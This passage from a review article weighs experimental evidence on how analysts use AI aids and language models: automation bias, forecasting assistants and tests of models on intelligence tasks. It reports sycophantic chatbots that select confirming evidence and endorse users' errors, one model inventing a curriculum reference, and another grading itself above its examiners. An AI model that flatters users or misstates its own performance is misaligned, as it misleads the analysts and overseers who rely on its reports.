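The table shows estimates of how many of these cases were real rejections, assuming that half the advice was correct and that first answers were as accurate as in practice.

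| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Counted as algorithm aversion (reported) | 229 | 718 |
| Trials with correct advice | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already correct | 199 | 414 |
| Correct advice contradicted the first answer | 59 | 382 |
| Participant rejected that correct advice | 30 | 304 |

On these assumptions, cadets rejected correct advice in about 6% of all trials, not 44%. When the advice would have corrected a mistake, cadets rejected it about half the time and the public about 80% of the time. The two groups may therefore have differed considerably, although the paper reports no difference.

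These estimates could be far off. First answers were probably less accurate under time pressure than during practice, at least for the cadets. If 65% of the cadets' first answers were right, they rejected about two-thirds of useful corrections, not half. The estimates for the public also look odd, because they imply that people accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice. The results would make more sense if the public's first answers were better than their practice scores suggest. Only the trial-level data could show the true rates, but the published 44% and 45% cannot be read as rates of rejecting good advice.

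"Aversion" may also be the wrong word for ignoring this adviser, because it was right only half the time and the cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. A cadet who ignored every recommendation would have done well. The experiment is not a good reason for an agency to push analysts to trust their tools more.

The study also did not measure errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not test whether participants had become less watchful.

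### When the aid is usually right

An adviser that is right half the time is also unlike most tools that an agency would buy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. This is probably because people stop checking a tool that they rarely catch making a mistake. However, the aids differed in consistency as well as accuracy, so noticeable periods of poor performance may be what keeps people alert.

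The cockpit experiment offers some support. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. The text of Skitka's report presents this as evidence that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but its table shows the opposite. The correlation does not prove that suspicion made the students careful, because those who checked the gauges more often would have noticed more of the aid's failures and so given higher estimates.

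Over-reliance can increase even as total errors fall. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10% of cases and an analyst catches 60% of its mistakes, so 4% of cases go wrong. A better tool is wrong in only 2% of cases, but because she trusts it more, she catches just 20% of its mistakes. Only 1.6% of cases then go wrong, so the agency is better off with the second tool, even though the analyst is much less effective at checking it.

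That calculation assumes that failures are accidental. A foreign service that learned how the tool works could choose when the tool fails. In the border case, the neighbouring army might disguise its missile launchers as fuel trucks, knowing that the classifier identifies vehicles by shape. The tool's excellent record on ordinary images would then make the analyst less likely to re-examine the image.

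### Trust and accuracy in text-based tasks

*The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance Paradigm* (Hoye, Caylor and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that came closer to the work of an all-source analyst, who mostly reads reports. The researchers gave 458 participants three simulated intelligence tasks and an automated aid that guided them by marking up the text in one of three styles. Participants who trusted automation more performed better with all three styles. The abstract does not identify the participants as analysts, despite the paper's title.

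This finding does not give agencies a reason to encourage trust, because the researchers randomly assigned the styles of markup but not the levels of trust. Trust may have helped people use the aid well, or people who found the tasks easy may have come to trust the aid.

Three of the same researchers later found a much weaker link. In *Human Interaction with the Output of Information Extraction Systems*, Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues (2019) tested online workers on a puzzle of 68 short sentences about a planned attack. Participants had to work out the attacker, target, time and place, which took up to seven separate answers.

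In the first experiment, 100 people solved one puzzle as plain text and another in which software had labelled people, places and events. They took longer with the labels and did slightly worse, with a median of 4.5 correct answers instead of 5. The second experiment used highlighting that the researchers made by hand to be as accurate and relevant as possible. Separate groups worked with and without the highlighting, and both had a median of 6 correct answers.

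Yet participants in the second experiment said they preferred to have the highlighting, by 89 to 35. Those who trusted automation more were more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.39), but trust was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.06). An agency that asks analysts whether they like a tool may therefore learn very little about whether it helps them. Zaroukian and colleagues caution that online workers may not behave like intelligence analysts. They also excluded about a quarter of the second group for answering too quickly to have read the text.

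Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, instead studied real incidents that tested people's trust in an AI tool. Such incidents can show what makes people in intelligence work trust a tool, but not whether that trust made their assessments more accurate.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The results of any one experiment could reflect an unusual task or tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

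People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

The combined result depended heavily on who was stronger alone. Where people were stronger, adding AI improved on both (0.46). Where the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Two tasks from the same group of experiments illustrate this. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time:

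| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the reliance model, but it is a problem for agencies because human review would be least useful where the tool could help most.

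The type of task mattered too. When people chose between fixed options, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was slightly positive (0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. An intelligence assessment involves both kinds of task, since the analyst must choose between exercise, bluff and invasion and then write the paper.

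*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. This raised the possibility that better AI or better experiments were reducing the loss.

A much larger update has not supported this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and combine studies of generative AI, and to repeat the search as new papers appear. The results from October 2026 closely resemble the earlier ones.

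| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

Most of the 1,955 results came from experiments that never tested the AI alone, so only a small part of the new evidence applies to the last comparison. The update also combines measures of accuracy, speed and creative quality, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Individual results varied so widely that no one can predict from the average how a particular tool would perform. Still, the same pattern has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

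A newer finding is that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation. The 2024 analysis had too few such experiments to tell whether this was true. For an agency, the finding suggests having a tool search images while the analyst judges a president's intentions, instead of having both answer the same question.

An agency would have to know which of the two is better before choosing between them, and agencies seldom learn whether assessments were right. Where the tool's output can be checked, as with labelled images, an agency could compare the two before deciding how much human review to require. For judgments about intentions, it would usually have to guess which is better.

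### Feedback and the limits of the laboratory

The lack of feedback may also make it harder for analysts to learn when to trust a tool. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 study. Only 10 included participants who learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (−0.17), and with it they tended to do slightly better (0.12), though the difference could be due to chance.

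The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, combinations clearly did worse than the better performer (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), although that estimate comes from only 24 results. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains where the AI gave explanations, but those gains were over people working alone, an easier comparison.

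An all-source analyst is usually like the participants who received explanations without feedback. A language model can give her fluent reasons to think that a president is bluffing, and she may never find out whether those reasons were right. An image interpreter has a better chance of finding out whether the advice was right, because a later photograph or ground report may show what an object was.

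Aircraft identification is much closer to the interpreter's work. The question has two possible answers, the picture usually contains everything needed to answer it, and the adviser supplies a single label. The cadet results are therefore reasonable evidence of how trained people might treat a classifier that labels vehicles in satellite images, although an interpreter would have far more time than the cadets' ten seconds and would probably know the subject better.

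For all-source judgment, the experiment is mainly useful as a warning. Some participants gave up right answers even when they could check them against the picture, and an analyst judging a president's intentions has no equivalent check. But unlike the participants, she has things like days to think, colleagues who comment on her draft and a reputation to protect. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more, so the cadets' 8.3% cannot be used as an estimate for her, or even as a lower or upper limit.

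Another difference is that every participant in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst may start from search results or a machine's draft. The students who missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce were closer to an analyst's situation, because they had no advice on those events to accept or reject.

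## Experiments with people who analyse with language models

An analyst can challenge a language model's answer or let the model write her draft. Researchers have tested how people use such models to answer questions, make forecasts, explore ideas and write. The experiment closest to intelligence work used soldiers studying intelligence, while most of the others used online volunteers.

### Soldiers and the Khan Shaykhun attack

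In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) based a 30-minute exercise at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich on a dispute over the source of sarin gas in Syria. The gas killed at least 86 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The American, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped it. Syria, Russia and Iran said a conventional bomb had hit a store of gas belonging to insurgents.

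The researchers recruited 30 serving soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and lost one for technical reasons. All worked from the same 50 news articles. About a third were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third were distractions that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". They randomly gave 14 soldiers an AI tool that answered whole questions with references, summarised articles, and tagged names, places and times. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph.

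The soldiers spent 25 minutes answering questions and citing a source for each answer. In the last five minutes they rated how likely various statements were and how confident they felt. To make the marking scheme, the researchers gave the same work to seven experienced military analysts, who had no AI tools and no time limit. They took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

| Type of question | Average points with AI tools | Average points with keyword search | Strength of the evidence |
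|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | 7.1 | 4.6 | Clear difference |
| Longer factual answer | 5.4 | 2.8 | Borderline |
| Argued answer | 5.7 | 4.1 | Could be chance |
| Total | 18.2 | 11.5 | Clear difference |

The total gap is about one standard deviation. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11.5 points, so the tools probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The AI group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts', with an average distance of 0.85 against 1.04, though this difference was only just statistically significant. The tools had no detectable effect on the soldiers' confidence, which is mildly reassuring.

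The evidence for a split between factual and argued questions is weaker than it looks in the table, because Nitzl and colleagues grouped the questions by how clear the gain was and only then looked for what each group had in common. Two of the three blocks of argued questions also came near the end, when both groups of participants were running out of time. The experiment did not show a clear benefit on argued questions, which take up most of an all-source analyst's time. But the AI group still scored higher on them, so the experiment did not show that the tools are useless for argument.

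The researchers also measured accuracy only against the experts' answers. That hardly matters for a casualty figure in a news article, but a soldier who moved closer to the seven German military analysts on the likelihood of a disputed explanation was not necessarily more accurate. The AI group and the control group both had a 30-minute limit, yet the researchers suggest that the tools save time partly because the AI group took 30 minutes and the experts took nearly four hours. One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the paper lists no conflict of interest.

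The researchers did not plant any errors in the tool's output, so the experiment cannot measure automation bias. Two trick questions came close to such a test. One was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was none. The other called for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and "nothing" was an acceptable answer. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that might fit the question. The paper does not report how many soldiers repeated these errors, which would have been useful to anyone designing oversight.

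Some soldiers noticed mistakes in the tags, and three stopped using the tags to find articles, for reasons such as the software labelling people as places. A fluent wrong answer with a reference attached may be harder to notice than a wrong tag.

### Professionals with a faulty or demanding assistant

A larger experiment, with management consultants, did use a task on which the AI was likely to fail. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, some of whom had access to OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better answers. Another problem, which 373 of the consultants received instead, required them to combine company figures with interviews. The researchers chose it because GPT-4 handled it badly.

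| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The consultants with AI were wrong more often, yet their answers read better. An agency that grades papers mostly on argument and clarity could give higher marks to less accurate work. The guide to prompting did not reduce errors and may have increased them, although the difference between 71% and 60% could be chance. The researchers picked the problem for its difficulty, so the figures show what can happen when a model fails, but they don't measure how often models fail. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which would probably solve this problem.

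Financial analysts are a closer match for intelligence analysts, since they also forecast from conflicting information under deadlines. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added a generative AI assistant to its platform at no extra charge. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compares reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after the assistant was added, using 46,853 pairings of a report and a firm.

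After the change, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports. The decline was mainly among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same observable information did not become less accurate. Xue and colleagues conclude that the analysts had more material than they could properly weigh.

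This was not a randomised experiment, and the researchers could see who cited FactSet but not who used the assistant. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the people being compared changed, though the researchers adjusted for many differences between them. Still, the result helps balance the soldiers' scores. The soldiers had 50 articles and one problem, so a tool that found things faster had almost no downside. An analyst who covers six countries may already have more reports than she can read.

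### Forecasting with an assistant

In forecasting, researchers can check answers against events that neither the participants nor the model could have known. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 online volunteers to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the exchange rate of the rouble. They randomly assigned each person one of three assistants:

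- GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the habits of superforecasters
- the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates
- an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all

People with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than people with the weak model. People with the deliberately poor assistant did just as well, with errors 28% smaller, even though that assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When asked directly for the number of migrants, it overshot by 471%, while the good assistant overshot by 20%.

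One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorts these averages. Many participants were off by several orders of magnitude, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The poor assistant suggested larger numbers and so did better by accident. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude it after seeing the data, but this seems reasonable.

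Even the poor assistant may have helped by giving people a rough idea of how large the answer should be. Someone who has no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day can gain from a bad estimate, but an analyst who has followed one army for ten years would gain much less. The experiment cannot settle this, because the comparison model was weaker and also gave no forecasts. The experiment also had no group working without AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise notes that the experiment did not isolate the mechanism.

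With the Bitcoin question again excluded, the poor assistant made the group's combined forecast less accurate, although the typical person became more accurate. The median forecast had an average error of 0.28 with the poor assistant, compared with 0.15 with the weak model and 0.11 with the good assistant. The group probably did worse because the shared assistant pushed people's errors in the same direction, so fewer of them cancelled out. With the Bitcoin question included, the poor assistant's group does best, so the finding is fragile.

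Schoenegger and colleagues also write that, after excluding the Bitcoin question, they found that the poor assistant reduced accuracy on harder questions. But only one hard question remained, about migrants, and the poor assistant neither helped nor harmed accuracy on it, since its users did about as well as those with the weak model (0.68 against 0.71).

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023. Several systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters without human help, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It is less clear whether a person adds anything to the model's forecast.

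In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) describes a pilot study of 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, but each person entered their own forecast. Some teams could use one of four language models. Ming then sorted the people on those teams into three types by how they had used the AI.

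| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone | – | 0.055 |

The nine people who checked a guess with the model did worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% every time. This would be a problem for agencies if it held generally, because analysts are commonly advised to form a view before consulting the tool. But these nine chose to work that way, and they may have been worse or more stubborn forecasters to begin with. The only comparison that doesn't depend on sorting people afterwards is between everyone with AI and everyone without it. Weighted by group size, the three types of AI user average about 0.136, hardly better than the 0.147 for people without AI.

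The data also contain oddities. People who adopted the model's answers should have scored about as well as the models, but they did much worse than even the weakest one. Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests an error in the records. Ming presents the work as a pilot and is preparing a larger replication. Until the replication is done, the results justify testing different ways of using a model but not choosing among them.

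### Models that agree with the user

If checking a guess with a model turns out to be harmful, one cause could be sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy can mislead people even when the model says nothing false.

Someone has seen some evidence, d₀, and tells the model which hypothesis they favour. The model responds with a new item, d₁. The person then updates by Bayes' rule:

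p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here p(d₁ | h) is how likely the new item would be if hypothesis h were true, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The update is correct if d₁ is a fair sample of what is happening in the world. An agreeable model picks an item that the person's favoured hypothesis predicts, so the person counts their own guess as evidence.

In the border case, suppose that an exercise and an invasion are equally likely, and that half of a large group of analysts name each one. Of the two kinds of report, the first makes up 80% of what an exercise would produce and 20% of what an invasion would, and the second makes up 20% and 80%. An agreeable model draws each analyst's report at the rates that would hold if that analyst's theory were true. After one report, the analysts who named an exercise put the probability of an exercise at 68% on average, and those who named an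 invasion put it at 32%. The average over everyone is still 50%, even if the army is about to invade. With more reports, each half becomes almost certain of its own theory, and the overall average still does not move. If the model had drawn reports at the rates of a real invasion, both halves would have put the probability of an exercise at 32% on average after the first report.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 online volunteers with a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was "three even numbers". In each of three rounds they stated a guess and their confidence in it. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another set of numbers that fitted the rule.

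| How GPT-5.1 chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary model behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Someone who thought the rule was "goes up by two" would see 8, 10, 12 and feel surer. Every example was true, so checking the model's facts would not have revealed the problem. Deliberate contradiction worked better than the ordinary model but less well than random examples. This is a reason for analysts to ask for a fair sample of the reporting as well as asking the model to play devil's advocate.

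The puzzle makes the effect easier to produce, because people's guesses are usually narrower than the true rule and confirming examples are easy to find. People would find evidence against a plainly wrong theory sooner. The task also took only about five minutes, and nothing was at stake. People in the random group were the most likely to leave before rating their final confidence, which suggests that fair evidence can be frustrating.

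*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a longer task, in which 24 students repaired two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Students relied on unhelpful advice in about 47% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one, and their programs performed worse. However, 71% of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots. No agency could copy the correcting chatbot, because it relied on a separate model with access to the solutions to identify each student's mistakes.

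Results on political opinions are mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. A one-sided choice of facts caused the change. Flattery made the conversations more enjoyable but did not change views. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

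Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less than the larger experiments did. They had 200 online volunteers discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed with nearly everything. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, whichever version they used. But this measure doesn't distinguish moves towards the middle from moves towards the extremes, so it could miss the effect the larger experiments found. Views moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 28% with the ordinary one, a difference in the direction expected from those experiments. Participants also lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the ordinary one.

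The ratings are more troubling for an agency choosing a tool, because volunteers trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.7 against 4.3 out of 5) and found it less respectful. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time and the ordinary one 60%. If analysts voted for their favourite assistant, they might well pick the one that gives in more often. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether the volunteers disliked the disagreement or just the tone.

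Experiments on personal quarrels point the same way but are further from intelligence work. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict with a model that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The comparison had no neutral model, so the difference between the two groups overstates the effect of agreement alone. The published research covered 2,405 people, and a single agreeable conversation reduced their willingness to apologise or repair the conflict by up to 28%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Giving the model a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect, and neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI, so a warning label on an analyst's screen may do little.

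### One-sided searches and drafts

An analyst can also bias the answer by how she words the question. One of the trick questions in the Bundeswehr experiment asked for signs of a conventional explosion, and the search tool returned some. An analyst who asks for signs that the president is bluffing might get a list of them and never learn that there are more signs against it.

People slant their searches even without a language model. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people wondering about caffeine typed "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects", and did not see their searches as biased. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) examined whether chatbot search makes this worse. Bo and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier work that people who search with a language model are more likely to ask questions that seek confirmation, and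 to rely on wrong results, than people who use an ordinary search engine. The participants in this research were not analysts. A tool that shows its sources, as the Bundeswehr one did, might reduce the problem, but nobody appears to have tested that with intelligence reporting.

Drafting tools can influence writers who have not asked for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 online participants to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

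The second effect matters more for analysis, because a manager can edit a slanted sentence, but an analyst who has adopted the model's view will defend it sincerely when the minister asks questions. Opinions about social media are probably easier to change than a specialist's judgment about an army she knows well. The question also had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether anyone became less accurate. A drafting tool that favoured accurate views would presumably move writers towards them as well.

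People seem to be less affected by how agreeable a model is when they write first and ask for comments later. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted emails, got feedback from one of the same four versions of the model and revised their own text. The emails improved slightly whichever version people used, and the version's agreeableness had no detectable effect on their final quality. However, writing an email, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, is very different from writing a key judgment, and a language model graded the emails for quality of writing.

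### The experiment nobody has published

No public experiment has yet measured how accurate working intelligence analysts are on ambiguous problems when they use a current model that is sometimes wrong. The Bundeswehr soldiers worked on a realistic problem, but they were students, and nobody tracked how they handled the tool's errors. The consultants were working professionals and their model misled them, but their problem had a definite answer and the model dates from 2023. The forecasting experiments used real outcomes but did not include intelligence analysts.

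Most studies of working analysts have not measured how AI affects their judgment. *SmartBook* (2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports. Its study included ten military personnel with up to ten years' experience of writing intelligence reports, far too few to detect a change in accuracy. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts who used an AI assistant on real alerts about possible computer attacks. The analysts chose which alerts to show the assistant, and because its reasoning influenced them, the researchers did not treat them as independent judges of whether it was right. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for work with public sources, found no paper that tested whether AI support led to better decisions.

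Such an experiment would be difficult but feasible. Historical cases have known answers, but those answers may be in the model's training data. Nitzl and colleagues had a similar problem when early settings of their tool let outside knowledge into its summaries. Unresolved questions avoid this problem, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes. The forecasting tournaments used such questions for four years. The researchers would also have to record each analyst's view before and after she consulted the model, and include enough cases where the model was wrong to see whether she noticed.

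## Tests of language models on analytic tasks without a human

Testing a language model alone is quicker and cheaper than running an experiment with people, because researchers can give it hundreds of problems without recruiting analysts. These tests measure the quality of the model's output, and sometimes how often it is right, but not how it affects a reader. Two models that are each right 85% of the time will affect an analyst differently if one makes obvious mistakes and the other makes plausible ones. The results also become outdated quickly because developers replace their models every few months, so a failure found in an older model is mostly a reason to repeat the test on a current one.

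### Grades for tradecraft and strategy

John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a recent graduate of its programme, ran the test that most resembles an agency's own quality control. With support from ODNI, they graded the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's rating scale for the tradecraft standards and compared the results with those of human analysts. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) reports that the models were weak at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments. They were rated highest for analysing alternatives, explaining implications and arguing clearly. The university's summary, from February 2026, gives no scores or model versions, so it supports a ranking of the models' strengths but not a claim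 that they write better or worse papers than analysts.

The ranking is plausible. A model can write a persuasive paragraph about exercises, bluffs and invasions from general knowledge, but it has to read one report closely and keep track of who told whom to warn the minister that the best evidence of a bluff comes from a source's friend.

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, tested strategic thinking more broadly. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes oral examinations of four commercial models in February and March 2026. Three panels, with eight examiners in total, asked each model two or three questions by voice from the college's official list, then asked follow-up questions of their choice. The models did not have the course materials.

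| Model | Average grade (maximum 4.33) | Letter grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ |

All four models passed on their combined grades, but a student must also earn at least a B in every category, and ChatGPT's lowest category grade was a B minus. Claude led in all three panels, which is better evidence of its advantage than the paper's very small p-value. The p-value calculation treats the 57 grades as independent, but they came from eight people who each graded the same performance in several categories.

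The examiners knew they were grading models, and no students took the exam alongside the models. One examiner's grades averaged in the A range, but in a later survey the same examiner rated the models below average to failing. Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts.

The follow-up questions revealed faults that the grades did not reflect. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini's answers got worse after 10 to 15 minutes, and it gave itself two As and an A minus, while the faculty gave it two Bs and a B plus. The voice mode may have caused some of the decline in Gemini's answers, since the voices also became garbled. The decline may therefore not apply to an analyst who types.

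All the models also conceded when examiners challenged them. When examiners challenged Claude on a planning error, it answered, "Of course. You're right." That was the correct response if the error was real. To measure whether a model concedes merely because it is challenged, examiners would have to challenge both right and wrong answers and record how often the model abandons each.

### Why good prose can carry a wrong judgment

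Neither the tradecraft scale nor the War College's marking scheme compares a judgment with what later happened. Suppose the neighbouring state in the border case has planted the story about a trade concession. A model drafts a paper that calls the source untested, judges an attack "unlikely", states low confidence in a separate sentence, sets out the rival explanations and names blood supplies as the sign to watch for. A reviewer could pass the paper on all eight standards that do not concern accuracy even if the army later attacked.

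A careful analyst could be misled by the same story. But when people wrote every draft, a clear paper was some evidence that its writer had understood the reporting, because it is hard to argue clearly about material one has not understood. The expert ratings of SWARM arguments showed that this evidence was already weak. A language model weakens it further by writing equally fluent prose for strong and weak cases.

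Automatic scoring can be worse than human grading at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) checked a popular measure that compares the meaning of two texts. A model's account of one fictional terrorist plot scored 0.81 against the correct solution, 0.81 against the solution to a different plot, and 0.79 against random text.

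### Connecting evidence across reports

Yousuf and colleagues tested whether models could uncover a plot that no single report describes, using three exercises popular in analyst training and competitions. In one, *Sign of the Crescent*, 41 invented reports conceal plans for attacks on a container ship, a train and the New York Stock Exchange, and 16 of the reports are irrelevant. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, all now several generations old.

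The language models were good at summarising but poor at speculating. Several versions of the system described the ship and the people connected to it, but none suggested that it might be carrying something dangerous. The researchers then added a memory that condensed each report to a short note, searched for related notes and merged them into growing theories. With this memory, the system scored 0.81 out of 1 for sorting relevant from irrelevant reports on *Sign of the Crescent*, compared with 0.65 for a simple clustering method, but its theories remained superficial.

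GPT-4 did no better than much smaller models, and Yousuf and colleagues concluded that the weakness was inherent to language models. But their paper also reports that early tests of OpenAI's o1, which works through a chain of reasoning steps before it answers, showed substantial improvement, which is a reason to doubt their conclusion. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) points out that models have since solved important open problems in mathematics, and gives this as a reason he no longer thinks they merely repeat what people know. Current models can also read all 111 reports in the largest of the three exercises at once, which some of the 2024 models could not.

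Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full exercises with a 2026 model. *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?* (2025) used two of them to test whether newer systems, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini-2, could recover the connections between people, which is only part of finding the plot. A rerun would need new reports, because the old solutions may be in current models' training data.

More recent work covers computer attacks. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) criticizes the use of multiple-choice questions in many tests, because security analysts almost never identify an attacker by picking from a list of options. The July 2026 review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* describes a test that followed the analysts' workflow instead. Models produced structured drafts when sorting and searching for material, but none wrote a report of acceptable quality on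 who was behind a complex attack. No paper in the review showed a model fully meeting the standard for verified intelligence, which includes tracing every claim to a source, calibrating confidence and showing where sources disagree.

Some intelligence is also numerical, such as daily counts of lorries crossing a bridge. NSPDI's *Testing Time* (2025), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, tested 13 models on recognising, telling apart and writing descriptions of such time series. Models that handle only language did worst, models built for time series did somewhat better, and models that handle both language and images did best. An analyst might therefore get a better answer by giving a model a chart instead of a column of figures.

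NSPDI also found that models expressed uncertainty poorly and that more time to reason often made their judgments more convoluted and less reliable. The second finding conflicts with the improvement from o1's extra reasoning, though the tasks were very different. The institute's summary does not name the 13 models, which are now more than a year old. Describing the shape of a series is also much simpler than inferring an army's intentions from it.

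### Structured techniques, sources and rewording

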